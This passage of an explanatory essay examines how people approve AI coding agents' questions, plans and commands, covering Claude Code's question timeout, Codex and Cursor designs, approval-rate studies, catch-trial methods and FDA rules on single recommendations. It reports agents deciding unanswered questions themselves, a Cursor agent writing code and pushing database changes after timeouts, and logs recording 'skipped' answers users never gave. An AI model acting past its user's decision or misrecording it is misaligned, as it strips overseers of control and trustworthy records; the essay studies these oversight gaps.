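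Anthropic reversed the default in version 2.1.200, which came out around 3 July, judging by the release-tracking page *anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200* on NewReleases. Anthropic's release note describes the timeout as opt-in, and the timer's code stayed in the program. Tsukuboshi (2026) adds in the companion Classmethod article, *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, that the setting works only in a user's personal settings file. A shared project therefore can't impose a countdown on everyone who works on it.

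Thariq, the Anthropic employee who made both the question tool and the change, explained the change on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Users had told him that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and colleagues who tried the timer liked it. He apologised and wrote that the change should have been opt-in and included in the list of changes. He added that he had not really intended the question tool as a safety gate, but realised that it had become one for some users.

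The timer never applied to permission prompts or plan approvals, which Anthropic had designed as gates, so those still waited for the user. But some users let the agent run commands without permission prompts, and for them it stopped only when it asked a question. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. If the migration agent asked such a user whether to try the switch on a test copy or on the live database, and the user was away for a minute, the agent could make the decision itself.

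Other users had the opposite problem. One who replied to Thariq described leaving a project to run for hours and returning to find that Claude had stopped early on to ask a question. A countdown avoids that delay but takes away the user's chance to answer. Critics mainly objected that Anthropic had made this choice for its users without telling them.

### What happens when nobody answers

Coding agents have handled unanswered questions in at least five ways.

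| Agent | If the user does not answer a question |
|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.198 (July 2026) | After 60 seconds, the model goes on using its own judgement |
| Claude Code from 2.1.200 | The agent waits, unless the user has turned on a timeout |
| Codex in its planning mode (July 2026) | If the question carries a time limit, Codex may settle it when the time runs out |
| Codex 0.154, test version (September 2026) | The agent continues working while the question waits |
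| Cursor (August 2026) | The agent waits until the user answers or skips |

In version 2.1.198, when the timer ran out, Claude Code sent the model the message "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far" instead of automatically taking the option marked "(Recommended)". The model could therefore pick another option or do something that wasn't on the list. It probably took the recommended option in most cases, since it had marked that option as the best a minute earlier and had received no new information since, but nobody has published a count. If this guess is right, the label and the timer together worked much like a default on the marked option.

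Alders's reading of the code fits the Classmethod article on the update better than Tsukuboshi's account of a preselected option does. Alders analyzed version 2.1.211, which still contained the timer code. A user who turns on the timeout should therefore expect the model to decide any question she hasn't interacted with.

Codex's questions can also have a time limit. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documentation lists the question tool as experimental and says it asks a user one to three short questions. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a guide that the software vendor Aident published under a pen name, describes an optional field in OpenAI's documentation that sets the number of milliseconds after which the program displaying the question may resolve it. The model fills in this field when it writes the question, so the same model can write the options, mark one as recommended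 and set how long the user has to object.

Mercer reports that Codex selects an answer after 60 seconds in planning mode, but doesn't say whether it selects the option tagged as recommended. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI offered no official setting to turn this off. Mercer suggests telling Codex to leave the field out and adding a small script that deletes the field before the question appears, because the instruction alone worked for only some users.

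*Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a version OpenAI was testing in September, in which the agent keeps working while its question waits in a list. The user can answer later or skip the question, in which case the agent gets no reply. New questions still show a countdown, which disappears once the user opens them, and Vaughan doesn't explain what happens if it reaches zero. This design removes most of the delay caused by waiting for an answer, but the agent may build on its own assumption in the meantime. A manager who picks the weekend plan after lunch could find that the agent has spent the morning preparing for replication.

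In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a timeout can leave a false record of what a person decided. In a thread on the company's forum, *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, a user reported that after its questions timed out, the agent went on to build a plan and tried to push database changes. In June 2026, a staff member wrote in another thread, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, that the question panel should now wait without a timer. The user testing it still got the message "Questions skipped by the user" without having touched anything. A reader of that log would conclude that the user had seen the questions and declined to answer. By August, a reply in *Freezes on "Asking Questions" During Long Runs* said the agent pauses until the user answers or skips.

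Software can also treat silence as a refusal. In November, Anthropic (2026) added a Claude Code setting that denies any action that would otherwise wait for the user's permission, then lets the agent continue its turn. An unattended migration would go as far as it could without the denied steps. This works better for requests to delete something than for questions such as which plan to use, where refusing every option leaves the agent with nothing to do.

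### Approved commands and rejected plans

Anthropic's most informative figures come from its August 2026 post announcing that Claude Code would start in "auto mode" for most individual and team subscribers. In that mode, an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. The company reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic published these figures, which are its own, to support a product decision, and it did not state the period they cover or what counts as rejecting a plan.

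Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. As with the careful manager who agreed 98% of the time, the rate alone can't distinguish reflexive approval from careful review.

A machine reviewer can have an equally high approval rate. OpenAI now uses a model to review many approval requests inside the company, arguing that the friction of constant requests harms security. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, 720 would have interrupted a user, and the model approved 713 of them, or 99%. Codex users still review requests themselves by default, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

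The 39% rejection rate is better evidence that people pay attention, because users who approved plans without reading them would be unlikely to reject that many. But the approval dialog presents only one plan, so a rejection shows that the user read it and wanted something else. It doesn't show that they compared it with alternatives, or that they would resist a "recommended" label on one of three options.

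Users may also reject a plan for different reasons. A user who sends back the replication plan and asks to rehearse the switch first has improved it, much as the sepsis physicians moved towards the AI's advice without adopting it. Another user may have changed her mind about the whole task. Nobody knows how many of the plans deserved rejection, so 39% could as easily be too low as too high.

The gap between the two rates has ordinary explanations. A plan arrives at the start of the work, when it is easy to send back, whereas permission prompts appear dozens of times during the work. People who ask for a plan have probably already decided to read it. Poor plans are also more common than dangerous commands, at least if the agent is competent. The figures suggest that it is better to ask for human judgement on the plan than on each command, but users were not randomly assigned to review plans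 or commands.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study to find out whether people notice a bad command. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

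The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. The full comparison below is calculated from the overlaps that Anthropic reports.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tester's approval to the automated check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. This suggests that a person who clicks through prompts adds very little to a machine check for obvious dangers. But the commands in the study were dangerous whatever the user wanted. A manager might still catch a harmless-looking command that would move the records on the wrong weekend, because only she knows the finance department's calendar.

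Sampling error is small for the overall result, with a plausible range of roughly 12% to 16%. The setting raises more doubt because the testers had no code of their own to lose and were paid to get through a session, so they may have been less careful than a programmer working on a live system. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands. If they refused 3%, as ordinary users do, then most of the 13.6% reflects people who noticed the danger.

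Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, not the same person over time. Approving may become a habit, but testers who got through many prompts may also have been faster clickers from the start, and Anthropic does not say whether it placed the command at random. Still, in the migration, a prompt to delete the old database would come near the end, after the manager had approved dozens of routine steps, when testers stopped only about 5% of dangerous commands.

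Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These results from actual work support the tester study, but the comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have worked on different things. Flagged sessions are also not typical.

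### What the approval record leaves out

An approval rate covers only the actions that still produce a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules for general-purpose programming tools that Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing every command. The 97% approval rate therefore leaves out commands that a user approved as a class months ago, even though that user exercises no more control over them today than someone who presses Enter at every prompt.

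Some recorded choices are also accidents. Several users replied to Thariq that clicking on the terminal window to bring it to the front was recorded as an answer. Another complained that Claude asked about a response that never appeared on screen. In both cases, the log would look the same as if the user had made a considered decision.

The companies have fixed some of these weaknesses. According to Vaughan, the test version of Codex won't accept an answer from a list of options until the window is tall enough to show all of them. Since the end of October, Claude Code has refused to let users approve a previously blocked action that they can't read in full. In November, Anthropic stopped add-on scripts in one of its cloud products from replacing a user's answer to a question, or the text of a plan, before Claude reads it. These changes make the record more accurately reflect what the user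 saw and did, but they can't establish that the user read what was on the screen.

Auto mode shortens the approval record. From 14 August, new sessions for the affected subscribers used it unless the user or an administrator had already set another mode, so whether they are asked for approval now also depends on a default. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. For high-stakes changes to systems in daily use, which would include the migration, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. Early results in the tester study suggest that they may do so more carefully if they see fewer prompts.

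Anthropic's post doesn't give the rate at which users choose the option marked "(Recommended)", although it would be easy to calculate from a log that keeps both the question and the answer. Like the 97%, a high rate would not by itself show that users had stopped thinking, since an unbiased manager may also choose the marked plan almost every time.

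## How to test whether approvers choose or rubber-stamp

A well-informed manager may have good reason to follow a reliable "recommended" tag almost every time, so experimenters cannot tell from the share of tagged plans she accepts whether she is choosing or rubber-stamping. They can instead change something she sees, such as the tag or the content of a plan, and measure whether her picks change too.

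### What an agreement rate leaves out

Suppose two managers, Ruth and Omar, each decide 100 migrations. In every case they write down a pick, see which plan the agent tagged as recommended, and then make a final pick. The agent tags the best plan 70 times, and each manager's first pick is right 60 times. Each manager's first pick matches the tag in 50 cases, and is right in 40 of those.

| | Ruth | Omar |
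|---|---|---|
| First pick matched the tag | 50 | 50 |
| Switched to the tag when the tag was right (30 chances) | 26 | 14 |
| Switched to the tag when the first pick was right (20 chances) | 4 | 16 |
| Final picks that matched the tag | 80 | 80 |
| Final picks that were right | 82 | 58 |

Both managers agree with the agent in 80 of 100 cases, but in 50 of those 80 the tag changed nothing. Ruth is more accurate than she or the agent would be alone, while Omar is slightly less accurate than if he had never seen the tag.

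Counting only how often managers changed their minds doesn't help, because each manager switched in 30 of the 50 cases where their first pick differed from the tagged option. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither measure shows whether people were right to agree or switch.

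A high agreement rate is still a reason to look closer. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), a commentary on advice from the UK's data protection regulator, organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is harder to check because it requires evidence that an approval log doesn't contain.

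### Randomising the tag and the order

To measure the influence of the tag itself, an experimenter shows many approvers the same plans and decides at random who sees the tag. The label effect is then

label effect = P(plan chosen, marked) − P(plan chosen, unmarked),

where P is the share of approvers who pick the plan. If 65% pick the replication plan when it carries the tag and 30% when no plan does, the label effect is 35 percentage points.

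AI agents usually list their tagged plan first, which makes this figure hard to obtain. The experimenter therefore has to shuffle the order of the plans independently of the tag. The table gives invented results for the replication plan, which appears equally often in each of the three positions.

| | Listed first | Listed second or third |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 73% | 61% |
| No tag on any plan | 42% | 24% |

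Averaged over the positions, these figures give the 65% and 30% above. An experimenter who kept the agent's usual layout would compare a plan that is tagged and listed first with the same plan when it is neither. The difference is 73 minus 24, or 49 points, which overstates the label effect by 14 points. Position accounts for the other 14 points, so removing the word "recommended" from this dialog while leaving the plan at the top would remove only part of the agent's influence.

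The result also depends on what "unmarked" means. In the example, it means no plan has a tag. If the agent always tags a plan, the replication plan is unmarked only when a rival has the tag, and its share might then be 18% instead of 30%. The label effect would be 47 points, because it would include the picks lost to the rival's tag. A company that wants to know what would happen if its agent stopped tagging plans should use the comparison with no tag.

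Moving the tag at random is ethically problematic in live work because the agent would sometimes recommend a plan it rated lower. Hiding the tag from a random half of approvers avoids this, since everyone sees the same plans and any tag shown is the agent's real recommendation. A company with thousands of users could run this test easily.

### Planting a defect in the marked plan

People may use a label to settle close calls and still reject a bad plan, so a large label effect doesn't prove rubber-stamping. To test for rubber-stamping, the experimenter can run a catch trial, planting a known defect in the labeled plan, keeping the label and measuring how much less often people choose it.

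In the example, the defect could be that the replication plan omits the step that checks the copied records against the originals. If the plan's share drops only from 65% to 60%, about one in 13 of the people who would have picked it reacted to the defect, so the group is close to rubber-stamping. If the share drops to 15%, about three in four of them reacted. That share is below the 30% who picked the sound plan without the tag, so these approvers are choosing, even though the tag raised the plan's share by 35 points when nothing was wrong.

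A small drop can also mean the defect was too hard to see. The experimenter can check this by planting the same defect in the plan without the tag. If the untagged plan's share falls from 30% to 5%, people can recognise the defect when they read the plan, and the tag stops them from doing so. If it falls only to 28%, hardly anyone recognises the defect, and the trial provides no evidence about the tag.

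Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted faults in the work of an AI coding agent. Their 36 participants each used the agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and in the other two contained a silent defect, one that passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

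Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In a billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of 12 people corrected it. In a timetable task, the code merged two classes when one began just as the other ended, and only one of 12 corrected it. A test with only one of these defects would have over- or understated how well people review code, so a useful test needs several defects of varying difficulty.

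The defect must also be visible in the details the approver is shown. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single step. If a dialog describes each plan in one sentence, as Codex's does, approvers would miss the planted defect however carefully they read.

Some of the best defects conflict with something only the approver knows. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) describes Clover, a programming tool for students that suggests one line of code at a time, which the student accepts by pressing Tab. The researchers deliberately inserted suggestions that did not fit what the student was trying to do at that moment. They call them inconsistent rather than incorrect, because a student could still turn them into working code later. For the migration manager, the equivalent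 would be a technically sound plan that ignores the finance department's closing date.

The experimenter must also be sure that approving the planted item is a mistake. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set general rules in advance, such as "ask me before spending money". Participants in that group had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

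The group's 140 rules, at four per person, imply 35 participants and 245 unrequested actions, so about 60% of these actions went ahead. Participants who approved every action individually blocked about 20 percentage points more of them. The prompts did not recommend approval, so a label cannot explain these results. But some participants may have welcomed an unrequested action and approved it deliberately. That explanation is less likely when someone approves a plan without a backup.

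### Recording a pick before and after the tag appears

A catch trial shows whether a group notices bad plans, while Ruth's and Omar's records show how each of them responds when the tag contradicts their own judgement. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of record into a measure in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. A person decides, sees the AI's advice and decides again. The measure counts only cases in which either the person's first decision or the AI's advice was right, but not both.

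| First pick | Tag | Final pick | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the tag | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first pick | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first pick | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the tag | Incorrect AI reliance |

Two ratios summarise the outcomes, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a later experiment, writes them out as formulas:

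relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong accept correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right resist wrong advice. Ruth scores 87% (26 out of 30) on the first and 80% (16 out of 20) on the second. Omar scores 47% (14 out of 30) and 20% (4 out of 20). A manager who always followed the tag would score 100% and 0%, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse.

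In the experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, trauma staff had a relative AI reliance of 23% (15 of 66 cases) and a relative self-reliance of 94% (29 of 31). They were far from rubber-stamping the AI's advice, but they made little use of it when it was good.

The two ratios are more informative when reported separately than when combined. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. The overall share probably rose because explanations made people slightly more willing to follow advice in general.

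Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person's first pick matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on themselves. They also see a moral difference between a mistake that an adviser talks someone into and one the person would have made anyway. But the excluded cases matter for a safety check. In ten of the 100 migrations, Ruth and the agent favour the same wrong plan, and a catch trial counts these cases while neither ratio does. Such cases may be common if a manager forms her first pick by reading descriptions that the agent wrote.

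A low score for self-reliance isn't always a fault either. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no visible pattern. If all the agent's errors are random, a manager who is less accurate than the agent does best by always following it. Relative self-reliance is a fair test only if she could have noticed something in the wrong tags.

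A record of first picks also provides a benchmark. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing people's results with the best possible combination of their own prediction and the AI's recommendation. In the example, someone who knew only the two picks and how reliable each was would do best to follow the tag, which is right 70 times. Ruth was right 82 times, so she used something more, presumably her reading of the plans. If she could always tell which of the two picks was right, she would be right 90 times.

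Asking for a first pick changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure. Yet they also list making people think before or while they receive advice among the measures that improve how people use it. A manager who must commit to a plan before the tag appears will probably read more carefully than she would if the tag were there from the start. To measure this effect, the experimenter can randomly assign some managers to see the tag immediately and compare how often each group ends up with a defective plan.

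### Opened options, time and gaze

The first three tests use only what people pick. Software can also record what they do before picking, such as which descriptions they open and how long they stay on each. If the manager confirms the replication plan without opening the other two, she has not compared them. Opening all three is weaker evidence that she did, because people can open a page without reading it. If the dialog shows every description on one screen, the software can't record which ones people open.

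Dissanayake and colleagues collected an unusual amount of such data. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured their pulse, while the software recorded their typing, mouse movements, test runs and messages to the agent.

Time on the task was the clearest signal. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent defects they dealt with and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Part of that gap is probably the time it takes to fix a defect after finding it. Participants who succeeded also spent more of the task not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Using logged activity to measure attention would miss this.

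The gaze data were less useful. People who fixed a defect moved their eyes less often on average, but the 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other showed no consistent pattern. Their gaze paused more often per minute in the task they got right, the opposite of what the averages suggested. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish success from failure.

Whether participants caught a defect depended more on what they checked than on whether they checked. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, they did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running an example or asking the agent to review its own code. In 40 tasks they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, though in five of those 35 they did not see what the evidence meant. In the billing task, testing a charge together with an equal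 refund would have shown a nonzero balance where there should have been zero, while rerunning the example supplied with the task might not have revealed the defect.

Participants' confidence was no help, since they rated it four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when the researchers compared the same person's ratings across tasks. A manager who says she looked at this plan more closely than usual is probably right, but her claim to be more thorough than another manager is not good evidence that she is.

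Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in three studies with 12 people each. The agent browsed the web to answer questions and listed its steps. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of those attempts, the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

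The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between the designs.

In the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements into a new interface, with a green check mark beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with this interface and 73% with the old one. The published figures imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The gain came entirely from correct answers, two of which they had wrongly rejected with the old interface. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6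 with the old one.

The researchers suspect that the check marks contributed to this false confidence. A check mark resembles a recommended label, since both show the agent's judgement of its own work. The study was too small to settle whether the check marks had this effect, and it also changed many other features. But a company that asked its managers how confident they felt would have judged the new interface a clear improvement, while a catch trial would have shown that they let through as many wrong answers as before.

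### How many decisions a test needs

Small samples are a problem for most of these tests. Suppose a company expects 50% of approvers to pick a plan without the tag and 65% with it. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and p is their average, 0.575. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The test needs about 170 people per group, or 340 in all. The required number rises quickly as the difference shrinks.

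| Shares the test must tell apart | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 65% and 15% | 14 |
| 65% and 30% | 31 |
| 65% and 50% | 170 |
| 65% and 60% | about 1,470 |

A test can therefore identify careful approvers with a small sample, because a planted defect makes the share drop so far. Showing that approvers barely react is much harder. If 170 people see the sound plan and 170 see the defective one, and the share falls from 65% to 60%, the true change could range from a rise of about five points to a fall of about 15. The company could rule out a fall of 50 points but could not tell whether anyone had noticed the defect.

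These figures assume one decision per person. Decisions by the same person resemble each other, so each one adds less information. If each approver makes ten decisions, and the correlation between any two of them is 0.2, the company needs 2.8 times as many decisions. That is 476 per group instead of 170, but only 48 people per group to make them. The company can reduce the number further by showing each approver some plans with the tag and some without, which removes much of the variation between people.

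Results for one person remain uncertain even after many trials. A manager who catches all of 20 planted defects could still miss as many as one in seven over the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. Few managers will ever see 20 planted defects, so these tests are better for judging a dialog or a team than an individual.

### Planting faults in live work

In experiments with catch trials, people also see far more faults than they would at work. In Yan's experiment, seven of 18 actions went beyond the user's request, whereas an agent good enough to use every day might produce one seriously defective plan in several hundred. Research on visual search has found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a detection rate from an experiment full of faults is probably too optimistic. In Anthropic's study, each tester saw one dangerous command among ordinary ones,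 and only 13.6% of testers stopped it.

Each fault that people notice may also make them more alert for a while. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the evidence is weak. If the effect is real, catch trials placed close together will overstate how well people catch faults that come months apart.

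People who suspect a test also behave differently. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their code had done. One participant, who had failed a task despite feeling sure of all three, said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully from then on. Participants overall fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of the increase, but the first round is probably closer to how people work when they aren't expecting a trap.

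Testing people during their normal work avoids some of these problems. Airport security does this with threat image projection, software that adds a fake image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener reports a threat or lets the bag pass, and the software then reveals the test and records the result. Screeners know that the software does this but not when. The results show how many threats screeners catch, and the added images help keep them attentive by making threats less rare.

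When an airport screener misses a test image of a weapon, no weapon reaches the aircraft, because the bag never contained one. A failed test of plan approval must be just as harmless. If a manager approves a planted migration plan that has no backup, the software must block the plan before the agent acts on it, then show her the real plans. It must also mark the approval as a test in the log, or an auditor could later mistake it for her real decision.

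The UK Information Commissioner's Office has suggested a related idea for people who review automated decisions. *Human review*, part of its guidance for auditing organisations, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to make sure that a reviewer's input is meaningful. The office also recommends recording when reviewers overrule the system and what they considered.

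Planted faults cause more problems in plans than in bags. A screener can deal with a false image in moments, while a manager might spend an hour on a plan that nobody intends to carry out. She might also begin to treat a real fault as another test and approve it, believing the software will step in. The faults are also harder to write, because the same picture of a knife works in thousands of bags, but a convincing flaw in a migration plan has to fit that company's database.

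Threat image projection also depends on volume, because screeners examine many bags in every shift. Users of coding agents who approve dozens of commands a day are in a similar position, but a manager who approves one migration is not. Her company could give her plans from finished projects beforehand, some with a planted fault and some with the tag moved to another plan. Because she would know it was an exercise, her result would measure how well she spots a bad plan when looking for one, and she may do worse on the real migration.

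## How regulators treat one recommendation and a list of options

Regulators seldom know how a product's users would do in a catch trial, so they use other signs to judge whether a tool supports a person's choice or makes it for them. US medical software regulators have looked at how many options the tool gives. The EU's highest court has looked at how much weight the output carries, and the standards for patient decision aids concern how evenly the options are presented.

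### One output or several

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which legally include much of the software for diagnosing and treating disease. In 2016, Congress exempted software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria. Two of them concern the data the software uses. The third is that its purpose is "supporting or providing recommendations to a health care professional". The fourth is that the professional can independently review the basis for those recommendations and so does not rely primarily on them.

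These criteria set no minimum number of options, but the FDA in effect added one in 2022. That year's version of its *Clinical Decision Support Software* stated that automation bias may be more likely when software gives "a single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options". The agency reasoned that a user who sees one output is more likely to accept it without considering other information. Software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment therefore failed the third criterion and counted as a device.

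Software met the third criterion if it gave a list of options, even a prioritised one. The guidance's example is software that ranks the treatments for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Ranking a treatment first in effect marks it as the favourite. Under this reading, software directs the doctor's judgement if it shows one treatment alone, but only supports that judgement if it shows the same treatment above two others.

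The distinction between one recommendation and a list of options assumes that people who see several options will compare them. The later sepsis experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because physicians who saw two or three suggested treatments were no more critical of poor advice than those who saw one.

Industry lawyers had other objections. The law firm Sidley (2022) argued that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good when the software finds one outcome far more probable than the rest. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* called the FDA's reading inconsistent with the statute, which requires only that software support or provide recommendations. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), critics thought the rule "forced developers to engineer artificial choice into tools" even where clinical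 guidelines pointed to one best treatment.

These firms advise companies that the rule burdened, but their objection about artificial choice is sound. A doctor who sees one sensible treatment beside two that nobody would prescribe has no real alternative to compare it with. The list may make the sensible treatment look better tested than it is, as the filler plan did for the manager in the hypothetical example.

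### The 2026 exception

The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The FDA kept its reading of the law, so software that gives one specific output still fails the third criterion. But the FDA (2026) added an exception. It does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices when "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria.

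Lawyers disagree about what the new text means. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* reads it as allowing software that gives a single recommendation to count as a non-device. FDA staff contradicted that reading in a March town hall, published as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). They explained that such software fails the third criterion and that the agency chooses not to act. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the result is the same for developers, except that the FDA can stop tolerating such software. They also question whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety.

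The FDA deleted the sentence that contrasted a single output with a list. It still discusses automation bias in the guidance, but now under the fourth criterion, where it links the bias to the level of automation and to lack of time. The agency thus still distinguishes one output from several, but it has removed its published reason for doing so. Cooley criticizes the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004. That criticism of the citation is fair, but the experiments with pilots and doctors are better evidence that the problem exists.

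### Who decides that only one option is appropriate

The guidance doesn't explain how a developer should establish that only one option is clinically appropriate, as Covington points out in its analysis of the January text. When someone at the town hall asked about software that gives a single risk score, the FDA presenter replied that the exception applies "where providing a single risk score is clinically appropriate", which only repeats the condition.

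In practice, the developer first decides whether a single recommendation is appropriate, because it has to judge whether its product needs FDA authorisation. The software may then reassess this for each patient. One FDA example is a tool that lists several possible diagnoses, or only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Another tool recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, although doctors can often choose among several suitable ones.

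A system that makes a recommendation can therefore also decide that there are no alternatives to compare it with. In the migration example, the agent might conclude that the weekend and piecemeal plans are unworkable and show the manager only the replication plan. If the agent is right, this spares her two filler plans, but if it is wrong, it has hidden a workable one. She can't tell which has happened from seeing only one plan.

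### Whether the professional can check the advice

The fourth criterion offers some protection here. The guidance describes two tools that each rank treatments using a database of clinical studies. The tool for cancer drugs meets the criterion because it explains the ranking, provides the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The tool for depression treatments fails because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies, so the doctor lacks the means to dispute its top-ranked treatment.

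The manager would need something similar, such as the results of a rehearsal on a copy of the database. The single sentence per option in the coding agents' question dialogs would not be enough. A sixty-second countdown would also be a problem, because the FDA considers a professional with a time-critical decision unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours fails for this reason, though the FDA presenter added that not every 24-hour prediction does.

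The criterion concerns what the software enables doctors to do, and doctors who can check a recommendation may still not do so. Catch trials would be one way to find out whether they do. The FDA presenter had no specific recommendations when asked what evidence from usability testing would show that professionals can review the advice independently. In July, the agency asked for comments on how exempt software affects patient safety, including clinical decision-making, according to Mondaq's *Drawing The Device Line* (2026).

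### A scale instead of a count

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes to judge their risk by what they do and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels for what a device does: non-directive, action-directing, acting under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous.

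Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that risk would depend on how strongly the tool directs users towards an action. This approach suits marked options better than counting the options does, because adding a "recommended" tag to one of three options changes how strongly the tool directs users but not how many options it offers.

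It is less clear what would make advice less directive. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reports that a "talk to your doctor" line does not make it less directive. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) says the FDA is still considering this. The FDA's paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not binding. It invites comments until 19 October and states that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy.

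### When a score becomes a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent.

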